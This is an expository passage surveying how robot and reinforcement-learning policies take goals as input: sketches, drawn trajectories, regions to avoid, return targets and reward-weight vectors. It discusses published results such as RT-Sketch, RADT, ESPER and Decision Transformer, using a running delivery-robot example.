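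In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned embedding with exact distances, which was possible because shortest paths in a maze can be computed. This made no detectable difference in six of nine comparisons, and the differences in the other three were not all in the same direction. They then gave every maze cell a code of random numbers, which identifies the cell but contains no information about distance. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the success rate was 31.9% with the random codes, 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with the learned embedding. Describing the robot's *own* position in a richer way raised it to 83.9%.

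In these mazes, then, the goal input did little more than identify the destination. The confidence intervals are wide enough to hide differences of several points. The improvement from describing the robot's own position also did not carry over to robot-arm tasks, where Park and colleagues found their gains, so the quality of the embedding may still matter for arms.

### RT-Sketch

A drawing lets the user choose what to leave out. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a real one-armed mobile robot to rearrange objects on a kitchen counter from a hand-drawn sketch of the desired result. They started from about 80,000 recordings of people operating the robot, collected for RT-1, a policy that takes instructions in words. They used hindsight relabelling to make each recording's last camera image its goal.

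Drawing 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, so the researchers trained a network to turn images into line drawings. The network first learned from 1,000 internet images with five drawings each, and then from 500 drawings that the researchers made of the robot's final scenes. During the policy's training, the goal could be a line drawing, a coloured line drawing, an automatic edge outline or the original image. The policy learned to imitate the recorded actions given the goal and its last six camera views.

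Sundaresan and colleagues compared RT-1 given a sentence, RT-Sketch given a sketch, and a policy with the same design as RT-Sketch trained only on goal images. Each skill had 15 test scenes. The table gives the average distance in pixels between where the objects ended up and where they should have been.

| Test | Sentence | Sketch | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
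| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Knock a can over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Stand a can upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Move near, with extra objects around | not tested | 4.78 | 7.95 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 8.03 | 4.45 | not tested |

On the six ordinary skills, many of the differences are small compared with the spread between trials, which is mostly 1 to 3 pixels. People who watched the videos also rated the three policies about equally, except when the task was to stand a can upright. The sketch and image policies tended to put the can in the right place but leave it on its side. RT-1 stood it up, but in the wrong place. The sketch and the image both showed an upright can, so the format could express the request, but the policies didn't follow it. The pixel measure misses this failure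 because it records only where the object's centre is.

In the test with distractors, the researchers added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scene. The image policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and tried again. It retried excessively in 67% of trials, against 13% for RT-Sketch. Viewers rated RT-Sketch 1.5 times as high for doing the right task and 1.63 times as high for placing things correctly. Even without distractors, the image policy retried excessively in 7% to 40% of trials, depending on the skill, and sometimes knocked things off the table. Sundaresan and colleagues think it was trying to match every detail of the picture, as one would expect from an over-specified goal. But RT-Sketch also trained on a greater variety of goal pictures, which may account for some of its robustness.

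The 15 ambiguous instructions were of three types. Some named an object when several matched, as in "move apple near orange" with more than one orange on the counter. Others used position words that were rare in RT-1's training, such as "left apple", and a few were abstract, such as "complete the rainbow". Viewers rated RT-Sketch 2.39 times as high as RT-1 for doing the right task and 2.79 times as high for placement. Only the first type is strictly ambiguous. "Left apple" is clear enough, and RT-1 failed on such phrases because it hadn't learned them, so the comparison overstates the weakness of sentences as a format.

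Freehand sketches also led to larger errors than sketches traced over a photograph (7.21 versus 3.49 pixels when moving one object near another). Sketches traced by six other people worked as well as those traced by the researchers. A user can leave out detail to show that any of several objects will do. In one scene, a black outline matched several fruits on the counter, and moving any of them would have been correct. To specify the red one, the user would have to add colour.

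A sketch of the parcel at the office door looks the same whichever route the robot took. To ask for the long route, the user would have to draw the route itself, and RT-Sketch's training included no such drawings. RT-Trajectory, a related policy, takes a line drawn over the camera image as its input.

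## Regions to avoid and drawn trajectories

The delivery robot keeps taking the carpeted corridor because its users can send it only a destination. To ask for a different route, they need an input that also describes how to get there. Researchers have tried adding lists of regions to avoid and lines drawn along the desired path.

A task with a destination and forbidden regions is called a *reach-avoid task*. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) counts a run as successful only if it reaches a goal state without ever entering a forbidden one, so a single step on the carpet makes the run invalid. In the world with 10 states, specifying any set of other states to avoid along with the target raises the number of possible inputs from 10 to 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120, or from about 3.3 bits to 12.3 bits.

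### Obstacles in a fixed-length state

In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a robot-arm controller called RbSL on a fixed set of recordings. In its simplest task, the gripper has to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. The state is a list of 19 numbers, 10 for the robot and its surroundings and 9 for the obstacle's position and rotation. During training, each step the gripper spends inside a box around the obstacle adds a penalty of 1. RbSL learns one policy for reaching the goal, another for avoiding penalties, and an estimate of future penalties. The second policy takes over whenever the estimate exceeds a limit.

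In a simulator built to prepare for tests on a real arm, RbSL reached the goal in 96.7% of trials, compared with 78.3% for WGCSL, which only pursues the goal. RbSL's average cost was 0.98, compared with 1.49 for WGCSL. Cao and colleagues also compared RbSL with AM-Lag, which adds a cost penalty to the goal-reaching method of *Actionable Models* (2021).

Users of either policy can specify where the obstacle is, because its position is part of the input. They can't change its size, which appears only in the cost function. If training used boxes of width w and a user wants the arm to avoid a box twice as wide, the input and the arm's behaviour stay the same. Users also can't change the number of obstacles, because the state has a fixed length. In a maze task where each region adds two coordinates to a state of four numbers, a policy trained with three regions expects 10 numbers and can't accept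 the 14 needed for five.

A designer could get around much of this by adding a size for each region and reserving, say, eight slots, some of which may stay empty, but the input could then specify at most eight regions.

### Regions as a list of any length

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, remove that maximum with RADT. RADT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it accepts sequences of varying length. Its input starts with a prompt:

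$$(m,\ i_b,\ b_1, \dots, b_n,\ i_g,\ g,\ e)$$

The success marker m is 1 if the run that follows stays out of every listed region, and 0 otherwise. The symbols $i_b$ and $i_g$ mark the start of the regions and the goal g, and e ends the prompt. Each region $b_j$ is a box, given by a lower and an upper bound for every state variable. For a robot on a floor with two coordinates, (2, 0, 9, 1) could be a carpet from x = 2 to x = 9 and from y = 0 to y = 1. A second carpet adds four more numbers. The states and actions so far follow the prompt, and the network uses them to predict the next action.

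RADT trains on recordings of random movement, without any reward or cost function. Li and Zitnik extend hindsight relabelling, which turns the state a run happened to reach into its goal, to regions that a run happened to miss:

1. Make the run's last state its goal, and place boxes of random size and position around the state space. Set the marker to 1 if the run never enters a box, and to 0 otherwise.
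2. Copy the run, and keep drawing new boxes for the copy until its marker is the opposite of the original's.

Every run appears twice with the same actions, once as an example of avoiding the listed regions and once as an example of entering them. Goal relabelling alone couldn't distinguish a run across the carpet from a run around it, but the two get different markers when the carpet is on the list.

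After training, users always set the marker to 1. To see why this leads to avoidance, write B for the list of regions. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid s, g, B, m{=}1) \ \propto\ p(a \mid s, g, B)\; P(m{=}1 \mid s, a, g, B).$$

The marker makes an action more likely if the recorded runs tended to stay clear of the regions after taking it. Suppose half of the recorded runs turn left at a fork and half turn right, and 90% of the runs that turn left stay off the carpet, against 30% of the others. With the marker at 1, the probability of a left turn is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. RADT outputs a single action instead of probabilities, and training with squared error pushes that action towards an average of the recorded actions, weighted by these probabilities. RADT therefore learns a tendency to avoid the carpet, but not a strict rule against entering it.

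Li and Zitnik removed parts of this design and measured the share of steps that a simulated arm spent inside a forbidden box. The full system spent 4.9% of its steps there. Without the marker, the share was 62.9%, and training only on runs that avoided their boxes barely lowered it (61.4%). When the prompt gave each box's position but not its size, the share was 46.4%. Unlike the robots that performed almost as well without their instructions, RADT depends on this part of its input.

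### Tests on new sizes and numbers of regions

The main comparison covers 17 tasks, five with the simulated arm and twelve in which a point moves through a maze. The arm can pass through the forbidden boxes, whereas the obstacles in Cao and colleagues' tasks were solid. With a solid obstacle, any run that reaches the goal must have gone around it, so reaching the goal can't be measured separately from avoiding the obstacle.

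In 12 of the 17 tasks, the regions were larger or more numerous than in RADT's training. Li and Zitnik retrained the other methods for each of these settings but left RADT unchanged. The table compares RADT with AM-Lag, the strongest of the other methods. The last U-shaped maze comes from a separate stress test.

| Task | Steps inside a region: RADT | AM-Lag | Reached the goal: RADT | AM-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
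| Arm, box width 0.16 (as in RADT's training) | 4.9% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Arm, box width 0.20 | 16.4% | 25.5% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Arm, box width 0.24 | 40.9% | 45.7% | 100% | 96.4% |
| U-shaped maze, 3 regions (as in RADT's training) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 86.8% | 64.5% |
| U-shaped maze, 7 regions | 12.7% | 12.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| U-shaped maze, 20 regions | 29.3% | 24.4% | 91.2% | 79.0% |
| Maze with four dead ends, 7 regions | 6.5% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 81.5% |

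RADT did about as well on unfamiliar regions as a method retrained for them, and it reached the goal more often. The 35.7% reduction in cost that Li and Zitnik highlight is for boxes of width 0.20. The reduction is under 3% at 0.18 and about 10% at 0.24, where RADT still spent two fifths of its steps inside the box. AM-Lag was better at the width that both had trained on, and with 15 or 20 regions. The comparison with RbSL is less informative, because RbSL's success rates in the U-shaped maze with three to seven regions were 17.5%, 76.8%, 5.3%, 75.5% and 0.2%, which looks more like unstable training than a limit of the method.

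The cost measure also favours long runs. Five steps on the carpet count as 50% in a run of 10 steps but only 10% in a run of 50. Li and Zitnik chose it because a policy could otherwise lower its total by rushing through a region, but an owner worried about the carpet would want to know the number of steps on it.

RADT's flexibility requires more initial training, about 10 hours on one graphics processor compared with up to 2 hours per setting for the other methods. RADT therefore takes less total training time once a user wants more than about five settings.

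Li and Zitnik also tested avoidance in a simulation of 15 genes in developing heart cells, where each gene is on or off and each action flips one gene. They first ran RADT 200 times with nothing to avoid, found the intermediate state it visited most often, and then ran it another 200 times with that state listed as one to avoid. From one starting point, RADT had always passed through the state and now never did, taking a longer route instead. From another, where chance plays a larger role, it visited the state less often. In a third case, the state to avoid was the starting state, and RADT left it sooner.

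### Hard limits and preferences

The success marker is set to 0 if even one state falls inside a region, so the prompt expresses a hard limit, but the trained policy doesn't always stay within it. When Li and Zitnik ended every run at its first breach and counted it as a failure, RADT failed in 10.3% of runs in the U-shaped maze with one region and in 59.1% with seven. AM-Lag, retrained each time, failed in 11.3% and 56.3%. Some of the random layouts may have left no clear route, and the figures don't separate those cases.

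Avoidance is hard to learn even when the obstacles are fixed. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) reports that two simulated commercial robot arms had success rates of 96.1% and 98.8% for reaching a target, but 86.8% and 95.2% when they also had to avoid fixed obstacles. The paper concludes that the problem isn't solved in realistic settings.

An owner who says "stay off the carpet" may mean never cross it, cross it rarely, or cross it only when the detour is long. In RADT, the input is the same box in all three cases. RbSL has a limit on cost, but Cao and colleagues fixed it at an average of 1.5 per run before training. The next section, on return targets, covers policies that accept such a limit as a number at run time.

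### What a region can stand for

A region describes a set of states, so it can't directly express a rule such as "make no noise". The user can list the tiles if the robot is noisy only on the tiled floor, but there is no place to list if the noise comes from the robot's speed or from how it puts down a parcel.

But a box can cover more than a place if the state records more than position. Avoiding a box that covers the whole floor and every speed above 1 metre per second sets a speed limit. "Keep at least 20% of the battery" becomes a box that covers every charge below 20%, which is more useful than a target state, where the user has to name the exact final charge. If the state records whether a form is signed, avoiding "at the office with an unsigned form" makes the robot go to reception first. Formal task languages can express such rules more directly. Li and Zitnik's robot tests used only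 regions of space, so it's unclear whether RADT would avoid the other kinds of box without further training. "Use as little battery as possible" still can't be written as a box, because it sets no minimum charge.

### RT-Trajectory

A drawn line specifies the path the robot should take. In *RT-Trajectory*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a real robot arm on about 73,000 recordings of people operating the arm. For each recording, they computed where the centre of the gripper appeared in the camera image at every step and joined these points into a line on a blank image. The line's red channel shows what fraction of the run has passed. Green circles mark where the gripper closes on an object, and blue circles mark where it lets go. A second version, called 2.5D, also shows the gripper's height in the green channel. The policy receives this sketch and its last six camera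 views, but no words, and learns to imitate the recorded actions. As with goal relabelling, nobody has to label the recordings by hand.

Gu and colleagues tested seven skills that were not in the training data. For the two versions, people drew sketches on the first camera image. They compared these versions with RT-1, which takes a sentence; RT-2, which takes a sentence and was also trained on internet images; and a version of RT-1 that takes a goal image. Each policy had 64 trials.

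| Skill | Sketch | Sketch with height | Sentence (RT-1) | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a container | 75% | 75% | 0% | 8% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 67% | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| Restock a drawer | 92% | 67% | 42% | 42% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 0% | 38% | 0% | 17% |
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
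| Turn a swivel chair | 0% | 70% | 17% | 50% |
| All trials | 50% | 67% | 17% | 26% |

RT-2 succeeded in 11% of its trials.

Height information made the difference on the two chair tasks, because a line in a flat image doesn't show whether the gripper should move up or further away. Policies given sentences did badly even where the training data contained similar movements, because the wording was new to them.

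For each scene, Gu and colleagues tried several drawings on a separately trained copy of the policy and kept the first that worked. They don't describe a similar search for better sentences, so the comparison favours the sketches in this respect. Somebody drawing a first sketch should expect a lower success rate than the one reported. The scores record whether the robot completed the task, not how closely it followed the line.

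That distinction matters for a path constraint because the policy departs from the line when it needs to. Given a path that a language model had generated for opening a drawer, the robot missed the handle, tried again, and pulled the drawer open by its edge. This flexibility helps with imprecise drawings. With paths taken from videos of human hands, the policy picked up objects in 94% to 100% of trials, while a program that followed the same paths exactly succeeded in 42%. But a user who bends the line around a vase cannot indicate that the bend is essential. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting users mark regions where the robot must follow the line more strictly, for example near fragile objects. Marking the vase as a forbidden region would specify what to avoid and leave the rest of the route open.

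A sketch also leaves out force, since the circles show where to grip but not how hard. The line follows only the centre of the gripper, so it doesn't give the hand's angle. The colour shows relative timing, such as a slow start, but not how long the movement should take.

A drawn line can also become outdated, because the user draws it on the first image. If someone then moves the cup, the line still leads to its old position. *GT-VLA* (2026) handles this by having a model generate the remaining path from the gripper's current position, using the instruction and a target location. But the model then determines the path, and the user specifies only a target and a sentence. *MolmoAct* (2025) keeps the user's drawing, a line through at most five points on the camera image, and combines it with a written instruction. Five points allow four straight segments, which is enough to go around one vase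 but not to weave between several.

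## Return targets

The formats so far describe places or paths. A return target is a number, the total reward the user wants the policy to collect from now until the end of the episode.

### Training on the return still to come

Most reinforcement learning methods maximise the return. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making it an input instead. Training labels each step of a recorded run with the sum of the rewards that followed it. If a run earned rewards of 3, 0 and 5, its steps get the labels 8, 5 and 5. A network then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. This is hindsight relabelling again, with the return a run achieved in place of the state it reached.

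After training, the user supplies the first label. If the user asks for 8 and the first step earns 3, the program subtracts the 3 and the policy continues with a target of 5.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version in which the label also includes the number of steps left. In a small world, the trained policy amounts to a count:

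$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N_a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last $d^h$ steps and earn exactly $d^r$, and $N_a$ is the number of those that begin with action a. In the toy example, one action earns a reward of 2 and leads to a step with a reward of −1, while another earns 1 and ends the episode. The commands "2 in one step" and "1 in two steps" therefore select the first action, and "1 in one step" selects the second.

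The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer of 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it alongside a simpler method called RvS. The Decision Transformer processes a run as one sequence of return labels, states and actions. RvS uses a small network that receives only the current state and the target, and it matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. On nine such datasets the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points, against 47.7 for plain imitation without a target. But when Rawat simulated a shop pricing perishable stock, plain imitation already earned 96.8% of the best possible return, which left little for a target to add. RvS earned 97.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

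### What one number can select

Suppose the delivery robot was trained with a reward equal to speed plus quiet. The corridor and the long way each return 10, and the back passage returns 8. Given a target of 8, the robot takes the back passage, which a policy trained to maximise the same reward would never take. A target of 10 fits the other two routes equally well, so if the recordings contain equal numbers of each, the robot takes each half of the time.

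When two actions earn the same return, a network can output an action that is worse than either. Schmidhuber describes an agent that can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0) or on the right (action 1) for the same high reward. A network that outputs the average of the two actions gives 0.5 and steers the agent into the obstacle.

A user cannot request quiet alone with a return target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes an ideal Decision Transformer as a family of policies indexed by the target. Changing the target moves the robot along a single scale, and the training reward fixed what that scale measures. To request the back passage, the user has to know that it is the only route with a return of 8. A fourth route that scored 8 for speed and 0 for quiet would have the same return.

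Srivastava and colleagues include a step count in the command, so the user can request a duration as well as a return. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 on arrival, the corridor took 50 steps and the long way 100, so the command "1 in 100 steps" matches only recordings of the long way. The user can therefore override the trained preference for the corridor, as long as the routes differ in length.

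Srivastava and colleagues tested whether policies use the target return by giving one trained agent a range of targets in a simulated moon landing and averaging 100 episodes for each. The requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98. Training gave very inconsistent results when the target was simply appended to the state, so the researchers used network designs in which the target multiplies other signals and is hard to ignore. Some agents also failed to get very low returns when given low targets. Training kept only the best runs so far, so the agent saw few bad ones late in training.

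*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the return a policy obtains follows the target up to about the best return in the data and drops sharply beyond it. Yet according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), people generally set the target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the policy towards good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low target may lead the policy to imitate mediocre runs and that a high one takes it outside the data.

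A command to exceed a given return would serve a user who wants "as much as possible" better than a command to match it. Schmidhuber suggested a switch that changes the command from "this much" to "more than this much". With the switch on, training labels a run that earned 8 with a lower number, such as 4, 6 or 7. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn such commands in a simple choice task and in CartPole, where it balances a pole on a cart.

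### When a high return was luck

In a hypothetical choice, one option pays 5 for certain. The other is a gamble with a 10% chance of paying 10 and a 90% chance of paying nothing, so it pays 1 on average. The recordings contain each option equally often, and the user asks for a payoff of 10.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that results from unlimited data:

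$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here g is the target, $\beta$ is the behaviour in the recordings, and $P(g \mid s, a)$ is the probability that a recorded run went on to return g after action a. For a target of 10, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1 for the gamble and 0 for the sure payoff. Every recorded run that earned 10 had gambled, so the policy always gambles and earns 1 on average, while the recorded runs averaged 3.

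A target of 5 selects the sure payoff. A target of "more than 4" is safer than a target of 10, but one gamble in ten also meets it, so the policy gambles about 9% of the time and earns about 4.64 on average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this in three tasks that involve chance. The first is a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. Of the recorded runs that earned 1, a third had taken a gamble whose average payoff is −2.5, so a policy that imitates these runs earns an average of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17. The second is Connect Four against an opponent who leaves the rightmost column empty 20% of the time, and the third is a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average score in all three tasks is 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a standard method that learns the values of actions from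 recordings.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These scores use the best target for each method. For Connect Four, Paster and colleagues state that the Decision Transformer scored no more than 0.2, but their results table lists 0.8, so that comparison is unreliable. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer, because the added data also contained lucky runs.

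### ESPER

ESPER, the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, replaces the return a run happened to get with the average return of similar runs. It works in three steps:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups. It earns credit if the group helps to predict the agent's actions, and loses credit if the group helps a second network to predict what the environment does next.
2. A further network estimates the average return for each group.
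3. A policy trains by imitation as before, with the group average as the label.

The penalty in the first step keeps the sorting network from grouping runs by luck. The network learns to avoid a group such as "runs in which the gamble paid off", because knowing that a run belongs to it would help to predict the environment. It can still form the group "runs that gambled". In the example above, all gambles then get the label 1 and all sure payoffs get the label 5. No run has the label 10, and a user who asks for 5 gets the sure payoff.

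Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained by imitation can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that a run achieved it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did along the way. The final state of a run, like its return, often fails this condition, so imitation with hindsight-relabelled target states has the same weakness.

With ESPER, a user could set the 2048 policy to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The same recordings can also be grouped in many ways, and the choice of grouping affects the result.

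Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in environments that involve chance. In games against an opponent, an average may still be too optimistic. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in the recordings may only reflect a weak opponent, and uses the worst-case return as the label instead. So a target of 5 can stand for a return of 5 with luck, on average or at worst. The designer chooses the meaning before training, and a user who wants to be careful on one trip and daring on the next can't change that meaning by changing the number.

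### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return comes close to the target under three conditions. The target has to occur in the recordings with at least some probability $\alpha$. The environment has to be nearly deterministic, with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ that any step goes differently from usual. And the target has to shrink by each reward received. For runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

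$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and one recorded run in ten reaches the target, a run of 10 steps falls short by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. For 100 steps, the bound is 120, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 100. In a fully deterministic environment the shortfall is zero, so a target equal to the best possible return gives an optimal policy.

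Even when the user picks the best target, the policy's success rate depends on how often each action appears in the recordings. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all recorded runs. A policy that imitates successes therefore picks each action half of the time and succeeds in 50% of its runs, instead of the 90% it would reach by always picking the good action. The user can't improve this by changing the target, because the only other target is failure.

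Return targets also make it hard to combine the good parts of different runs. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain only two kinds of trip, both of which pass reception. The first earns 5 before reception and 1 after it, and the second earns 1 before and 5 after. The best trip would follow the first kind as far as reception and the second kind from there, for a return of 10. But both kinds start with the label 6, so the labels don't show which beginning is better, and no recording matches a target of 10.

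Methods that learn values step by step don't have this problem. They estimate a value of 5 from reception onward and add it to the 5 or the 1 earned on the way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. They also construct a deterministic task with runs of $H$ steps in which it needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs to learn the better first action, or about 10 billion when $H$ is 20. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proposes a model-based form of return conditioning to combine trajectories.

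### Success conditioning as a cautious improvement

These results compare return conditioning with the best possible policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) instead compares it with the behaviour in the recordings. Russo proves that, for the general method of imitating actions from runs that met some criterion, exact conditioning gives a new policy that meets the criterion at least as often as the old one. In the example of the rare good action, the success rate rises from 18% in the recordings to 50%.

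Russo also shows how large the improvement is. At every state, three quantities are equal:

- the relative improvement from switching to the new policy's choice of action at that state;
- the distance between the old and new policies, measured by the chi-squared divergence;
- the *action-influence*, which is the variance of the success rates across the recorded actions, divided by the square of their mean.

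If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recordings contain both equally often, the action-influence is 0.0001. Conditioning on success then raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, although always choosing the better action would give 50.5%. When success conditioning fails, it tends to leave the policy almost unchanged.

In the gambling case, if the criterion is "a return of exactly 10", the recorded policy meets it 5% of the time and the new policy 10%, which is the best any policy can do. The new policy follows the request, but the user probably wanted a high average return, which an exact return target doesn't express.

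Russo describes a criterion that does match the average. It rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The sure payoff of 5 then counts as a success half the time, and the gamble counts as one only when it pays 10, which is 10% of the time. A policy that imitates the successes takes the sure payoff 83% of the time and earns 4.33 on average, up from 3.

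Return thresholds such as "more than 4" fall between these two. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5, with many results near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds find the reliable option much faster than the faithful criterion does. Very high thresholds favour the volatile options and lower the average payoff below that in the recordings. His results describe exact conditioning and mostly leave out errors from limited data or imperfect networks.

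### Targets with several numbers

A single target return can't distinguish the corridor from the long way because the training reward has already added speed and quiet together. Schmidhuber's commands could contain several numbers from the start, such as desired amounts of reward, time, energy and pain. Later, the Constrained Decision Transformer took a target return and a cost limit, and Pareto Conditioned Networks took one target per objective.

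With separate targets for speed and quiet, (10, 0) selects the corridor, (0, 10) the long way and (4, 4) the back passage. The user can now request another trade-off, including the back passage, which no weighted sum of the two scores would rank first. If the labels mean "at least", the user can also make the threshold request. A recorded trip through the back passage then also counts as an example of "at least (3, 3)", while trips by the other two routes don't.

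A cost limit works the same way. Suppose the designer counts each step on the carpet as a cost of 1 and uses speed as the reward. A target of speed 4 and cost 0 then selects the back passage. Unlike with RbSL, the robot-arm controller, the user can set a new limit for each trip. The cost label again has to mean "at most". If it means the exact cost, a robot whose best route takes 3 steps on the carpet will try to take 10 when given a target of 10.

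Luck affects costs as well. The robot might skid onto the carpet in 20% of trips on a shortcut but never on a detour. If the recordings contain equal numbers of both, a cost target of 0 matches 80% of the shortcut trips and all of the detours. The robot then takes the shortcut in 44% of trips and ends up on the carpet in about 9% of all trips.

Setting several targets also makes it easier to request an impossible combination. A speed of 10 and a cost of 0 are each common in the recordings, but they never occur together because the only fast route has a carpet. In the formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, $P(g \mid s)$ is then zero and the policy is undefined. A trained network will still output some action, but whether it misses the target speed or exceeds the cost limit depends on its training, and the user can't tell which in advance. Srivastava and colleagues note that choosing commands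 well generally requires estimating which ones are feasible.

A designer can replace an impossible request with the nearest recorded outcome. If the user asks for 10 in both speed and quiet, the back passage is nearest by straight-line distance, about 8.5 away compared with 10 for the other two. If differences in speed count double, the corridor is nearest, at 10 compared with 13.4 for the back passage. So by choosing how to measure distance, the designer makes a trade-off that the user thought they were making. It is safer to show the user the recorded outcomes and let them choose one.

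A user can't request low battery use through any of these inputs if training had no battery label. Schmidhuber's scheme allows labels for any property that a program can check in a recorded run, even "visit this state at least three times but not more than five". If the recordings include the battery's charge, the designer can compute the missing labels without collecting new runs, but the policy still has to train on them before the user can make that request.

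## Reward-weight vectors

With a list of return targets, a user asks for a certain amount of each reward. With a weight vector, the user states how much each reward matters and leaves the amounts to the policy. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the environment gives several rewards at each step. A weight vector $w$ turns them into one number by a weighted sum, or *linear scalarization*:

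$$r_w(s, a) = w_1 r_1(s, a) + \dots + w_m r_m(s, a)$$

A policy π(a | s, w) takes the weights as its goal input. Only their ratio matters, so they are usually scaled to add up to 1. If the delivery robot's user gives speed a weight of 0.3 and quiet a weight of 0.7, the corridor scores 3, the long way 7 and the back passage 4, so the robot takes the long way. Changing the weights is the most direct way to request a new trade-off.

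### Training one network for all weights

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) studied an agent whose weights change while it learns. In their Minecart game, a cart collects two kinds of ore, sells them at its base and burns fuel on the way. The weights are the prices of the ores and the fuel. The possible weights divide into seven regions, each with a different best behaviour. In one region, fuel costs so much that the best behaviour is to collect nothing.

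Abels and colleagues' network takes the weights as input, estimates a separate return for each objective, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. To keep the network from forgetting old weights, they train it on every recorded step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights from earlier in training. This works because the rewards for each objective are recorded separately, so they can be combined later using any weights, much as hindsight relabelling gives an old run a new goal.

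Runs recorded under one set of weights may be of little use for another. For example, a robot trained only with a high weight on speed has few recordings of longer routes. Abels and colleagues therefore keep a second store of complete runs, chosen so that their returns vary widely across the objectives.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, sample random weights throughout training and share what the network learns between them. The standard training target for an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under the same weights. Their version also searches over other weights $w'$:

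$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a', w'), \quad \text{where } (a', w') \text{ maximises } w \cdot Q(s', a', w')$$

Here $Q$ is the network's list of estimated returns. Suppose the network has learned under the weights (0.9, 0.1) that the corridor earns (10, 0), but under (0.6, 0.4) it has so far found only the back passage. Under (0.6, 0.4), the standard update values the junction at 4, while the new update uses the corridor's estimate and values it at 6.

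Sharing matters more as the number of objectives grows. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives and 3,003 ways to divide it among six. Yang and colleagues tested six objectives in a tree with 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. Averaged over random weights, their agent's result fell 0.6% short of the best possible, compared with 1.6% for a network trained with the standard update. Both methods did worse with 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, their agent scored 321 and the standard network scored 163, though the results varied a lot between runs.

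These tests check whether the policy follows its weights, and it largely does. They don't check whether weights can express every sensible trade-off, because Yang and colleagues built the tree so that every fruit is the best choice for some weights. They also designed another test, a treasure hunt, to have no outcomes that weights would miss.

### A route that no weights select

The delivery robot's back passage is such an outcome. All three routes are on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. If speed has weight $w$ and quiet has $1 - w$, the scores are

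$$\text{corridor: } 10w, \qquad \text{long way: } 10(1 - w), \qquad \text{back passage: } 4w + 4(1 - w) = 4.$$

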